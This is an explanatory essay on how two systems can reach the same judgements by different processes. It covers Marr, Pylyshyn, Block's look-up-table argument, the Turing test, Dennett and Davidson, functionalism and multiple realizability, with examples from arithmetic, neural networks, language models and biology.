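# Same judgement, different process: whether two systems can classify alike and reason differently, and why the difference is hard to put into words

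## What it means to judge alike and reason differently

Cognitive scientists distinguish between the answers a system gives and how it reaches them. The distinction matters most when two very different systems sort the same cases into the same categories. A librarian and a computer program, for example, may both mark the same two hundred websites as reliable or unreliable. Anyone can observe that they agree, but their agreement doesn't show whether they followed similar steps. Philosophers of mind have long argued over how much that matters. Psychologists ask the question about people, neuroscientists about brains, and computer scientists about artificial neural networks, which are the best-studied case of human-like judgement by a nonhuman mechanism.

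A *judgement* is the answer a system gives when it sorts a case into a category, such as "dog" or "reliable source". The *process* is the steps and intermediate states by which the system gets from the case to the judgement. The *mechanism* is the physical or network parts that carry out the process, such as nerve cells, wires, or a hand with a pencil. One mechanism can carry out several processes, as when the same person works out a restaurant tip in two different ways, and a process can also run on more than one mechanism.

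### Three levels of description

The best-known way to separate judgement from process comes from the vision scientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), he used the example of a supermarket cash register and argued that fully understanding it takes three levels of description.

Marr's top level describes what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for the goods in two piles costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Marr points out that these conditions are enough to define addition.

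The middle level is how the machine does it. The designer has to choose how to write the numbers and which *algorithm*, or step-by-step procedure, will turn the input into the output. Most registers use ordinary decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when a column passes nine. The bottom level is the device itself. Marr remarks that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register, though one runs on nerve cells and the other on wires and transistors. His stranger example is a machine that Hillis and Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to play tic-tac-toe using the same standard algorithm as ordinary computer programs.

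The middle level concerns process, and much of it is a matter of *representation*. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses for that information. Thirty-seven, for instance, is 37 in decimal, XXXVII in Roman numerals and 100101 in binary, which uses only ones and zeros. Each notation makes some facts about the number easy to see and others hard to see. It is easy to tell whether a number is a power of ten when it is written in decimal, and whether it is a power of two when it is written in binary.

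Herbert Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978) gives a geometric example of reaching the same answer by different processes. A vertical line divides a rectangle twice as long as it is high into two squares, and a diagonal joins two opposite corners. Do the two lines cross inside the rectangle? One could prove a theorem from the axioms of plane geometry, give each point coordinates and solve two equations, or make a drawing and look. All three methods start from the same information and give the answer "yes", but people generally find the proof hardest and the drawing easiest. Simon therefore calls two representations informationally equivalent if each can be rebuilt from the other, and computationally equivalent if the same conclusions also take about the same amount of work.

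In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a similar distinction for whole systems, in terms that are still used. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same output for every input. They are *strongly equivalent* if they do so by the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. A basic operation is a step that contains no smaller steps of thought or calculation. The child and the cash register could be strongly equivalent despite being made of different materials, provided that a single step for one is also a single step for the other. Pylyshyn thought that an explanation of human thinking has to meet this stricter standard.

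In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) equate weak equivalence with agreement at Marr's top level and strong equivalence with agreement at his middle level. However, they consider Pylyshyn's standard for strong equivalence too demanding for comparing brains with computers, so they rename it "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a looser match on seven features of an activity, including trial and revision. Pylyshyn's sense of "strong" is the better one to use when the question is whether the steps themselves match.

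### Three ways to test a number

There are at least three ways to work out whether 4,827 is divisible by 3, and the problem is simple enough to examine in full.

Procedure A adds the digits: 4 + 8 + 2 + 7 = 21. If the total has more than one digit, A adds again: 2 + 1 = 3. The single digit that remains is 3, 6 or 9 exactly when the original number is divisible by 3. Here it is 3, so the answer is yes.

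Procedure B works through 4827 from left to right and carries a remainder. Dividing 4 by 3 leaves 1. Placing that 1 in front of the next digit, 8, gives 18, which leaves 0. The next digit is 2, which leaves 2. Placing that 2 in front of the 7 gives 27, which leaves 0. The last remainder is 0, so 4827 is divisible by 3. This is the short division children learn at school, except that nobody writes down the quotient.

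Procedure C does no arithmetic at all. It consists of a *look-up table*, a stored list that pairs every input with its output. Somebody has prepared a list of the numbers from 1 to 9,999 with "yes" or "no" beside each, and C finds 4,827 and reads off the answer. (The philosopher Ned Block built a famous argument about intelligence on a vastly larger table of this kind.)

The three procedures give the same answer for every number up to 9,999, so a person who saw only the answers could not tell which procedure produced them. Their results differ at five digits. For 10,002, adding the digits gives 3 and carrying the remainder gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, so both methods show that the number is divisible by 3, but the table has no entry for it. C, the table, is therefore weakly equivalent to the other two only up to 9,999. Extending it to 99,999 would make it ten times as long, and it would still fail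 at six digits.

The limited range in the example is normal. Mathematicians sometimes prove that a program will always compute a given function, but testing can cover only a finite part of the inputs, as Pylyshyn notes in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998). When researchers say that a person and a machine judge alike, they mean that the two agreed on the cases somebody tried, and usually only on most of those.

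The procedures also differ in how their running time changes with the input. Adding digits and carrying remainders both take more steps as the number gets longer, roughly one per digit, while the table takes one look-up for a number of any length it covers. Pylyshyn uses this kind of difference to tell algorithms apart. Total time is a poor guide because it also depends on the machine's speed. However, look-up takes constant time only on a machine that can fetch an entry by its name in one basic operation, as ordinary computers can. On a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that stores symbols along a tape, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of entries, according to Pylyshyn. Looking up the answer is therefore a different process on different machines.

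### Whether adding digits and carrying a remainder are the same process

Procedures A and B look different on the page. Side by side, they look a good deal less so.

| Digit read | A: total so far | B: remainder so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 |
| 7 | 21 | 0 |

In every row, the number on the right is the remainder when the number in the middle is divided by 3. This is because 10 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. Putting a remainder r in front of the next digit d makes the number 10r + d, which equals 9r + (r + d). Since 9r is a multiple of 3, the new remainder depends only on r + d. Carrying a remainder from digit to digit is therefore the same as adding up the digits and removing the threes at each step.

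Whether the two procedures count as one process or two depends on the *grain*, meaning how finely one describes a process. Both fit this coarse description: go through the digits in order, keep a tally that preserves the remainder, and answer "yes" if the tally ends on a multiple of three. The table doesn't fit the description because it keeps no tally.

A more detailed description distinguishes A from B. For a number made of a hundred nines, the digit total reaches 900 while the remainder never exceeds 2, so the two need very different amounts of memory. They also differ in which numbers require extra work. The digits of 4,827 add up to 21, whose digits have to be added again, whereas the digits of 1,002 add up to 3 and need no second sum. Carrying a remainder takes four steps for both numbers. Under the strictest version of Pylyshyn's test, two algorithms differ if the resources they use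 vary differently across even one pair of inputs, so A and B are different algorithms.

Two people who both say that they "carried the remainder" can still differ, without either of them noticing, in how they work out that 27 leaves 0. Most adults remember that nine threes are 27, so their Procedure B contains a small look-up table. A child might count up in threes instead.

Adding the digits also depends on notation, and works because people write numbers in base ten. In binary, 4,827 is 1001011011011, which has eight ones, and 8 is not divisible by 3. A computer that added the binary digits would therefore get the wrong answer. Pylyshyn observes in his notes that computers routinely do arithmetic in a completely different way from the one people learn at school, because the operations available to them are binary.

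Mathematicians have not settled when two procedures count as the same, and some doubt that it can be done. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. One version uses division. For 21 and 6, dividing 21 by 6 leaves 3, and dividing 6 by 3 leaves nothing, so the answer is 3. Another version keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger, so 21 and 6 become 15 and 6, then 9 and 6, then 3 and 6, then 3 and 3. The subtracting version takes several steps to do what the dividing version does in one, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that makes them two algorithms. But the difference disappears if both are programmed on a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes,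 because the natural way to divide there is to subtract repeatedly.

A later paper, *When are two algorithms the same? Towards addressing Hilbert's 24th problem* (2025), proposes a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no rule, based on the transformations that turn one program into the other without changing what it computes. This approach seems more promising because it lets us say that adding digits is close to carrying a remainder and far from looking up a table, as most people would surely want to say. The question of process is still meaningful without an exact rule, but a claim that two systems "reason differently" is incomplete until someone specifies the level of detail at which they are being compared.

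### How a neural network classifies

Somebody wrote down the steps of all three procedures. With an artificial neural network nobody does.

A network consists of many simple processors, called *units*, joined by connections. *Questioning Foundations*, a chapter of Michael Dawson's textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, describes the classic form. Each connection has a *weight*, a number by which it multiplies the signal that passes through it. A unit adds up everything that arrives and converts the sum into its own level of activity, between 0 and 1. Suppose that a unit receives signals of 0.9 and 0.2 through connections with weights of 2 and −3. The sum is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, and a commonly used S-shaped curve turns 1.2 into an activity of about 0.77. The unit does nothing else. (Many newer networks let the activity go above 1, but the principle is the same.)

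Units are usually arranged in *layers*. For a photograph, the input layer might hold one number for the brightness of each dot. Those numbers pass through the weights to a second layer, then a third, and so on to the output layer, which has one unit for each category. If the "dog" unit is the most active, the network's judgement is "dog". An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network holds at one point while it handles a particular input. Activations are the intermediate states of the process, as 21 is when adding digits, though each may contain thousands of numbers.

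The weights come from training. They start out roughly random, so the first answers are worthless. A training program shows the network a photograph that a person has labelled, compares the output with the label, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with many examples. The programmers choose the number of layers and the rule for adjusting the weights, but they never write an instruction such as "look for ears", and they could not point to the weight that detects ears.

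Suppose someone trains a network on the numbers up to 9,999, each labelled "divisible by 3" or "not divisible by 3", until it gets them all right. Its correct answers are consistent with several ways of classifying the numbers. The network might do something close to adding digits or carrying a remainder, or it might in effect store a table of the training examples. It might also do something that matches no procedure anyone has described, or do one thing for some numbers and another for the rest.

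Anyone with a copy of the network can record each multiplication and each sum, but that record is too detailed to show whether the network adds up digits. Pylyshyn quotes Allen Newell and Simon, who studied how people solve problems. They warned that when a description is too detailed, the choices along the way look capricious, because a higher-level plan determined them.

A *large language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. Current models use a design called the transformer. The training program has the model predict the next word or piece of a word in a passage, adjusts the weights according to how far off the prediction was, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The developers then train the model further to answer requests. When a user asks whether a website is a reliable source, the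 model computes a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The judgement is the assessment in the resulting text. Nobody wrote a procedure for assessing websites, and the same weights also produce recipes and translations.

### The questions that follow

Two systems can agree on which numbers are divisible by 3 and still use different processes, at least over a limited range of numbers. But that is a narrow task with a fixed right answer. It is less clear what to expect of a judgement such as "reliable source", which draws on a great deal of knowledge. Wide enough agreement may leave little room for the process to vary, or there may be more ways for it to differ.

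Marr thought that behaviour can help show whether two systems reason differently, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when they reach their limits or lack a crucial piece of information. The missing entry for 10,002 is a failure of this kind. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, an essay on how psychologists test models of mental processes, argues that the usual kinds of evidence cannot decide between rival models unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. If that is right, one also has to examine what happens inside the system.

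The remaining question is why a process that works so reliably is so hard to put into words. Adding up digits can be explained in one sentence because every intermediate state has a name that people already use, "the total so far". Nobody has named the thousands of numbers in the middle of a network, and it isn't clear that all of them have a meaning that a name could capture. People also recognize a dog at once but can say little about how they did it.

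## The view that agreement in judgement is what counts

On one view, two systems that agree widely enough both make judgements, however different their processes are. Its defenders argue that we can say a judgement took place without knowing the process behind it, though they accept that scientists can study that process. Everyday life seems to support this view, since people credit one another with opinions about dogs and websites without examining anyone's brain.

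### Turing's test

The best-known form of the view comes from Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator. Turing asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, the interrogator has to tell a computer from a person.

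Typing hides the voice and the body but leaves almost any subject open, and each answer can prompt another question. Turing compares the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote. His examiner asks the author of a sonnet why a line mentions a summer's day rather than a spring day. The author replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the author answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A machine that contained only a recording of someone reading the sonnet would fail at the first question.

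Some critics held that a machine might produce all the right words and feel nothing. Turing replied that, by their standard, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. People avoid this conclusion through what he calls a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected most critics to accept his test rather than doubt that other people think. But one reason people don't inspect each other's brains is that they already assume those brains are much like their own, and they can't assume this about a machine.

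Turing also considered that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's and fail the imitation game for that reason. He called this a very strong objection but thought the objection wouldn't matter if a machine passed. Passing is therefore evidence that a machine thinks, though failing shows very little about whether it does.

### Why the process might not matter

In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) explains why it can be reasonable to leave the process out. People predict each other by taking what he calls the *intentional stance*, which means treating someone as having beliefs and desires and expecting that person to do what makes sense given them. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick flies at them. It would be hopeless to make the same prediction by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles.

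Dennett argues that beliefs are real because they are part of a real pattern. By his test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose a picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, apart from two dots in the whole picture that are the wrong colour. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white, repeat, except for dots 57 and 88" is shorter. Talk of beliefs passes the test because it lets us predict a great deal of behaviour from very little information.

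Dennett then produces striped pictures of this kind in two ways. One program prints clean stripes and scatters random errors over them. The other starts with blurred clusters of dots and sharpens them by picking small groups of dots at random and giving each group the colour of its majority. Someone who looks closely can tell the results apart, because the first program almost always puts the edges of the stripes at dots 10, 20 and 30, while the second sometimes puts them at 9 or 11. Even so, he argues, someone describing the picture can sensibly say "stripes" and ignore how they were made. This seems right, but it depends on what the description is for, since someone betting on the colour of dot 9 has good reason to ask which program is running.

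Donald Davidson reached a similar view by asking how one could understand a stranger from behaviour and surroundings alone, without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of what the stranger believes. He called this *radical interpretation*. If the stranger utters the same word whenever a dog appears, the word probably means "dog" and the stranger probably believes that a dog is there. This works only if the interpreter assumes that the stranger is mostly right about obvious things. For Davidson, then, broad agreement is necessary for identifying someone's beliefs at all, and not just a sign that the person has them.

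Two interpreters may still describe the same person differently. Dennett reports that Davidson compared this to giving the same temperature in Fahrenheit and in Celsius. Dennett goes further and imagines two people who each predict most of what a woman called Ella does, although one expects her to kill herself and the other doesn't. A detailed study of her brain might have settled what she would do, but he argues that it would not have shown which of them had described her real beliefs, because there is no further fact about which description is right. If he is right, looking for the process behind a judgement is a poor way to find out what someone really judged.

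Neither Davidson's interpreter nor Turing's interrogator examines the internal processes that produce the words. The interpreter has more evidence, though, because the interrogator sees only text and can't check whether the machine says "dog" when there is a dog in the room.

### Block's machine

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that judging whether a system is intelligent requires examining its internal processing. He starts with the best definition he can find for his opponents, which is that intelligence, in the sense of being able to think or reason at all, is the capacity to give sensible replies in conversation, whatever the other party says. The last condition means that a machine can't qualify merely because its judge asked easy questions. The word "capacity" covers people who are paralysed or who choose to act stupid.

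Block's next premise is that two people could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. A very large, well-funded team could therefore, in principle, list every such conversation in which one party replies sensibly throughout. The team might base the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine searches this list for conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three lines so far and prints the fourth line of one of them. It always has a sensible reply, so it meets the definition.

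The last premise is that the machine isn't intelligent. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the team member who thought of the pun and put it on the list. Since the machine has the capacity without being intelligent, intelligence can't be that capacity. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the process that produces it, a doctrine Block calls *psychologism*.

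An opponent might say that Block has merely given "intelligent" a new meaning. Block answers with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Nobody who learned this would still call Jones a genius, and they wouldn't need a new meaning of "genius" to change their minds, because people already accept that a good performance can mislead.

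Block's conclusion is narrower than many readers suppose, because his argument excludes at least one kind of process without requiring a human one. He also imagines Martians who behave just like humans, trade with them and write for their journals. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from human ones. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to decide on that basis that the Martians weren't intelligent.

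### Whether the machine could exist

The obvious difficulty is the size of the list. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^1000, or 10^4000, possible strings of a thousand words. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but leaving those out still leaves far too many to store. Block's rough estimate allows 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations of a hundred sentences, so even if each atom could store one conversation, there would be room for only one in every 10^1420.

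Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimated that a judge limited to 500 characters and mostly to common words could make about 3.3 × 10^367 different remarks in a single turn of the conversation. The smallest volume physicists usually consider is a cube with sides one Planck length long. The observable universe has room for only about 2 × 10^185 of these cubes, so the table for one turn wouldn't fit.

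Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a Turing test a memorizing machine could pass. He assumed speech runs at 200 words a minute, with five characters per word and one bit of information per character, or about 16.7 bits per second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so a test of *t* seconds needs roughly 2^(16.7*t*) entries. A machine that stores *N* bits could therefore pass a test of about log₂(*N*)/16.7 seconds.

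Shieber then made the store as large as he could, with one bit in every Planck-sized cube of a universe whose size he estimated from its age. It would last for 36.6 seconds of conversation, and a universe ten times as wide would add only about 0.6 seconds. A machine that large would also be far too slow, because no signal can cross it faster than light. Allowing for this lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, or some 90 words, and a stricter estimate of how much information a region of space can hold lowers it to 18 seconds. At the same speaking rate, the thousand words in the calculation above would take five minutes.

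Block foresaw this objection and thought it missed the point. He was arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. Such a claim has to hold in every possible case, just as a definition of "triangle" has to hold for triangles too large to draw. One unintelligent machine that meets the definition is enough to refute it, even if the machine could never exist. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case a small space could store unlimited information.

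He also suggested that a smaller table with some added tricks might do as well as an ordinary, easily distracted person. This part of his reply is weaker because, as McDermott points out, nobody has proposed tricks that would make the table much smaller. A programmer who worked out how to track the topic, handle grammar and draw on knowledge of the world would be doing serious research in artificial intelligence. The resulting program would no longer be a look-up table, and it would be much less obvious that it lacked intelligence.

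### What survives of each side

Block was right that sensible conversation doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, and Dennett seems to have conceded something close to this. He told Block that he favoured an amended definition, which requires the sensible replies to come from a method that avoids explosive growth in searching. Block replied that the amendment gives him what he wanted, because it puts a condition on the process. Block seems right about this.

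McDermott disputes the premise that the table is unintelligent. If scientists ever had a working computer model of a mind, he argues, an automatic procedure could in principle rewrite it step by step into an enormous table, much as software engineers rewrite programs to run faster. Anyone who believed the model had thoughts should then say the same of the whole table. This makes the premise less certain than it first appears, but one could equally conclude that some rewriting destroys whatever made the original intelligent, even though the answers stay the same.

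Turing's defenders can still claim that good conversation is evidence of a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates this claim from the stronger one that good conversation logically guarantees a mind, and Block's machine counts only against the stronger claim. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who find nothing in Turing's writing to suggest that he meant to define thinking. They read him as claiming only that a machine thinks if it does well in the actual world. In the actual world, a machine that keeps up a conversation for an hour is not looking up its replies in a complete table.

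This defence works only for open-ended questions. A table of yes-or-no verdicts on two hundred websites would fit on a few sheets of paper, so the arithmetic about atoms does not apply to it. Two systems can therefore agree on every verdict without giving much reason to think that both considered the websites. We get better evidence by asking why a site is unreliable, what would change the verdict, and how to judge a site that is not on the list.

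The questioner also has to ask probing questions. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program, ELIZA, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. According to Block, a mention of "my father" could trigger a question about what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately, but people who set out to test the program soon saw through it.

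### The dispute over language models

Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a much stronger result. Judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time. They took OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular sort of character. They took ELIZA, a program included for comparison, for the human 23% of the time.

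A large language model is far too small to contain Block's table, and it isn't a human brain either. Block's argument therefore doesn't settle whether the model judges anything.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), argue that people often rule against such systems too quickly. One mistake is to treat a poor result as proof of incompetence when something incidental, such as the form of the question, interfered. The other is to conclude that a system was never really competent because it reached a good result in a nonhuman way. They call this second mistake *mechanistic chauvinism*, and Block warned against it with his Martians. But Millière and Rathkopf don't think behaviour alone is enough, and they want researchers to combine careful behavioural experiments with studies of the mechanism.

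Richardson and colleagues give the process a larger role. They hold that intelligence consists in the activity of trying, failing and revising, and that the finished answer is only a trace of it. They think the Turing test can establish only weak equivalence. But they too reject the demand that the process be human. They find the same cycle of trial and revision in honeybee swarms choosing a nest site and in slime moulds building networks.

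The disagreement is therefore about which features of a process matter, and here Richardson and colleagues have a harder case to make. Their seven features include returning to a problem over time and being answerable to other people. These fit a scientist or a painter very well, but they fit less well with someone who glances at an animal and says "dog", which is surely a judgement. One could reply that the glance relies on years of earlier learning, but a network's answer relies on earlier training too, so the argument would have to be about what kind of learning counts. Richardson and colleagues do say that models trained on finished texts miss most of the failed attempts behind them, because people rarely record their failures.

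One of their examples helps the other side more than they suggest. Centaur is a language model further trained on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts human choices in new tasks better than models that psychologists designed for those tasks. But Richardson and colleagues report that its predictions often still fit people's choices when researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading, which suggests that it wasn't relying on the meaning of the instructions. This is good evidence that Centaur doesn't reach its choices as people do. But the researchers got this evidence by changing the questions and checking the answers, as an examiner in an oral examination would. Shieber makes the general point that a Turing test can itself provide evidence of whether a system meets the extra conditions philosophers place on intelligence.

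### Consciousness

More is at stake if the question is whether a system feels anything. Whether to call a network's classification of a website a "judgement" may be partly a choice of words, but whether the network can suffer doesn't seem to be. If we get that wrong, we could ignore real suffering or spend a great deal of effort protecting something that doesn't suffer.

Many philosophers who think a machine could be conscious are *functionalists*. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing and wanting it to stop. Anything with a state that plays this role is in pain, whatever it is made of. Functionalists disagree about how much detail the role includes, which is the problem of grain again.

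The coarsest version considers only inputs and outputs. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson call this input-output functionalism and, as McDermott notes, reject it because of Block's machine. A functionalist can exclude Block's machine by requiring internal states that affect one another as human beliefs, desires and pains do. Against this version, Block imagines a humanlike body controlled by a crowd of tiny people who together reproduce the whole organization of someone's mind. Many people find it hard to believe that the crowd adds up to one more mind. William Lycan replied that the scale misleads us. A visitor shrunk to the size of a molecule inside a living brain would see particles bouncing around and might find it just as hard to believe that anybody was feeling anything.

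A functionalist could exclude the crowd too, by requiring a match down to the chemistry of nerve cells, but that would also exclude the Martians and perhaps some animals. Stevan Harnad arranges the possibilities as a ladder of tests, from matching a person in typed conversation, to matching everything a person can do with a body, to matching the internal workings, and finally to matching everything that anyone could measure. Each step rules out more rival theories. The ladder doesn't show where to stop, and it is hard to see what would. People can check a proposed standard for arithmetic against cases they already agree on. For consciousness, each person is certain only of their own case, which matches itself at every level of detail and so can't show which level is enough.

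Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raise a different difficulty in their essay *What Has Feelings?* (2023). Researchers who study animals look for behaviour that feeling would explain. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel, for example, found that hermit crabs were less likely to leave their shells after an electric shock if the shell was of a kind they preferred. The crabs seemed to weigh the shock against the value of the shell, and they had no human descriptions of pain to copy. A language model has learned from an enormous number of such descriptions, so it can produce the signs people look for whether or not it feels anything. Andrews and Birch call this the *gaming problem*, though the model needn't intend to deceive anyone.

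An invented example shows why the evidence is weak. Suppose a model trained on human text would give a moving account of its pain 95% of the time, whether or not it felt any. Hearing the account then shouldn't change one's opinion in either direction, so the gaming problem isn't evidence that language models feel nothing.

The problem is less serious for ordinary abilities. If a system that learned to imitate people doing sums gets new sums right, it can do sums, whereas a system that learned to imitate people in pain may only be good at describing pain.

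## The view that the same judgement can rest on different processes

Block's argument excludes look-up tables, but it doesn't show how much the remaining processes can vary. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think they can vary a great deal. Their best-known argument, though, is about what minds are made of, and two systems made of different materials could still follow the same steps.

### One mental state, many mechanisms

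In the 1960s some philosophers held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Hilary Putnam (1967), in *Psychological Predicates*, thought this was far too ambitious. If pain is one particular physical and chemical state, then every creature that feels pain must be capable of that state, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses. A single creature that felt pain without it would refute the theory, and Putnam thought it very likely that such a creature exists. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state. The underlying idea is what philosophers call *multiple realizability*, that different physical mechanisms can give rise to the same kind of mental state.

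Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) applied the idea to other subjects. One example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good because people spend the coins they trust least and hoard the rest. Money can be shells, paper or a signature on a cheque, and these have nothing interesting in common physically. Pylyshyn makes the same point about payments sent as codes over a computer network. An economist who could describe only how objects move would never discover the law.

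Putnam's argument shows that mechanisms can differ, but it doesn't show that processes do. Simon imagines two computers, like the IBM 709 and 7090, that process information in essentially the same way, although one has much faster hardware. Every operation takes longer on the slower machine by the same factor. The 709 used vacuum tubes and the 7090 used transistors, but a program could go through the same steps on both. Putnam's argument leaves open the possibility that a person's pain and an octopus's are also the same process carried out by different mechanisms.

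Similar mechanisms can also carry out different processes. Simon points out that one physical system can support several representations, because programmers can build a new set of operations on top of the hardware's own. Researchers found different procedures inside similar neural networks trained to add hours on a clock face. Mechanism and process can therefore vary independently, so evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

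Confusing matching outputs with matching processes has affected research. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are at best a way of implementing the symbol-handling procedures that psychologists had already described. If implementation doesn't matter to psychology, psychologists can ignore the networks. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) objects to this argument. A network with several layers can approximate any function, including one from a symbolic theory, but this shows only that the outputs can match. Someone has to interpret the network to find out whether it follows the symbolic procedure or a different one.

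### What an explanation of thinking has to name

Pylyshyn's claim about process goes further than multiple realizability. He held that an explanation of how people do something has to specify both the algorithm and the basic operations that make it up. He called the stock of basic operations the *functional architecture*. Two systems can give the same outputs and differ in both their algorithms and their functional architectures.

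Pylyshyn (1987), in *Computers and the Symbolization of Knowledge*, gives the example of finding ships in aerial photographs. A program could look for "signatures", such as patches of a certain size and shape that usually turn out to be ships. Or it could use knowledge about ships and harbours, such as that ships float on water and tend to lie near docks, and that a rectangle jutting out from the shore may be a dock. Pylyshyn thought human experts do something like this, even when they describe it as "just looking". On clear photographs of an ordinary port, both programs might mark the same ships, but they would probably disagree about a barely visible ship beside a pier.

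Pylyshyn also argued that predicting behaviour isn't enough. His example is a box that sends out electrical pulses. A double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, and the order reverses only after a certain longer pattern. A computer model could easily reproduce this, but he thinks we would learn almost nothing from it about how the box works. The box is sending English words in Morse code, in which a single pulse is *e*, a double pulse is *i* and the longer pattern is *c*. The regularity comes from the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*", not from the box's wiring, and it would vanish if the box sent German.

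It takes separate evidence to show that an operation is basic, as LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* notes. Pylyshyn's article *Computation and cognition* (1980) proposes a test by which an operation isn't part of the fixed architecture if people's goals or beliefs can change how it behaves.

Pylyshyn applied this test to an experiment in which Stephen Kosslyn asked people to memorize a map, picture it and focus on one place, such as the church. The experimenter then named another place, and people pressed a button when they could "see" it. The farther apart the places were on the map, the longer people took. Many psychologists concluded that mental images are laid out in something like space. Pylyshyn asked people to imagine a light going off at one place while another came on elsewhere, and the distance no longer made a difference. He concluded that the delay came from people's beliefs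 about what scanning a picture involves. This is good evidence that the delay isn't fixed, though perhaps people do have a spatial image and don't need to scan it when a light comes on.

Representations matter too, because the way information is stored can affect how much work it takes to reach a conclusion. Simon extended his rectangle problem to test how much people can get from a mental picture. The rectangle is twice as long as it is high, with a diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right. A second line runs from the top right corner to the middle of the bottom side and crosses the diagonal below the second line's midpoint. Is the part of the second line below the crossing longer than the part between the crossing and the midpoint, and if so, by how much?

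In Simon's informal experiments, most people who pictured the figure could tell that the lower part was longer, but fewer than half could tell that it was twice as long. With coordinates, the second answer is hardly harder to find than the first. If the rectangle is 2 wide and 1 high, the diagonal is *y* = 1 − *x*/2 and the new line is *y* = *x* − 1, so they cross at a height of 1/3. The midpoint is at a height of 1/2. The line therefore rises 1/3 below the crossing and 1/6 between the crossing and the midpoint, so the lower part is twice as long.

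The same thing could happen with websites. Suppose one librarian remembers a site as a single score, another remembers it as a list of past mistakes, and both call it unreliable. If someone asks whether to trust its football results, only the librarian with the list can check whether any of the mistakes were about football. The two representations aren't even informationally equivalent, since you can work out a score from the list but not the list from the score.

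### Lobster stomachs and human eyes

Biologists have measured cases in which different parts produce nearly the same result. In the lobster, a small group of nerve cells drives a steady stomach rhythm by firing in a fixed order. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, built a computer model of this circuit with three cells. They made several versions of each cell, allowed several strengths for each connection, and simulated every combination, which gave more than 20 million circuits. About a fifth fired in the right order. Some 450,000, or about 2% of the total, also matched the timings found in real lobsters. Some of these circuits had almost indistinguishable rhythms even though their cells and connections had very different settings.

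Human colour vision is a case closer to judgement. It depends on three types of light-sensitive cell called cones, and the balance between the responses of the long-wavelength and medium-wavelength types helps to separate red from green. In *Organization of the Human Trichromatic Cone Mosaic*, Heidi Hofer and colleagues (2005) imaged the retinas of living people and found that the ratio of long-wavelength to medium-wavelength cones ranged from 1.1:1 to 16.5:1 among men with normal colour vision.

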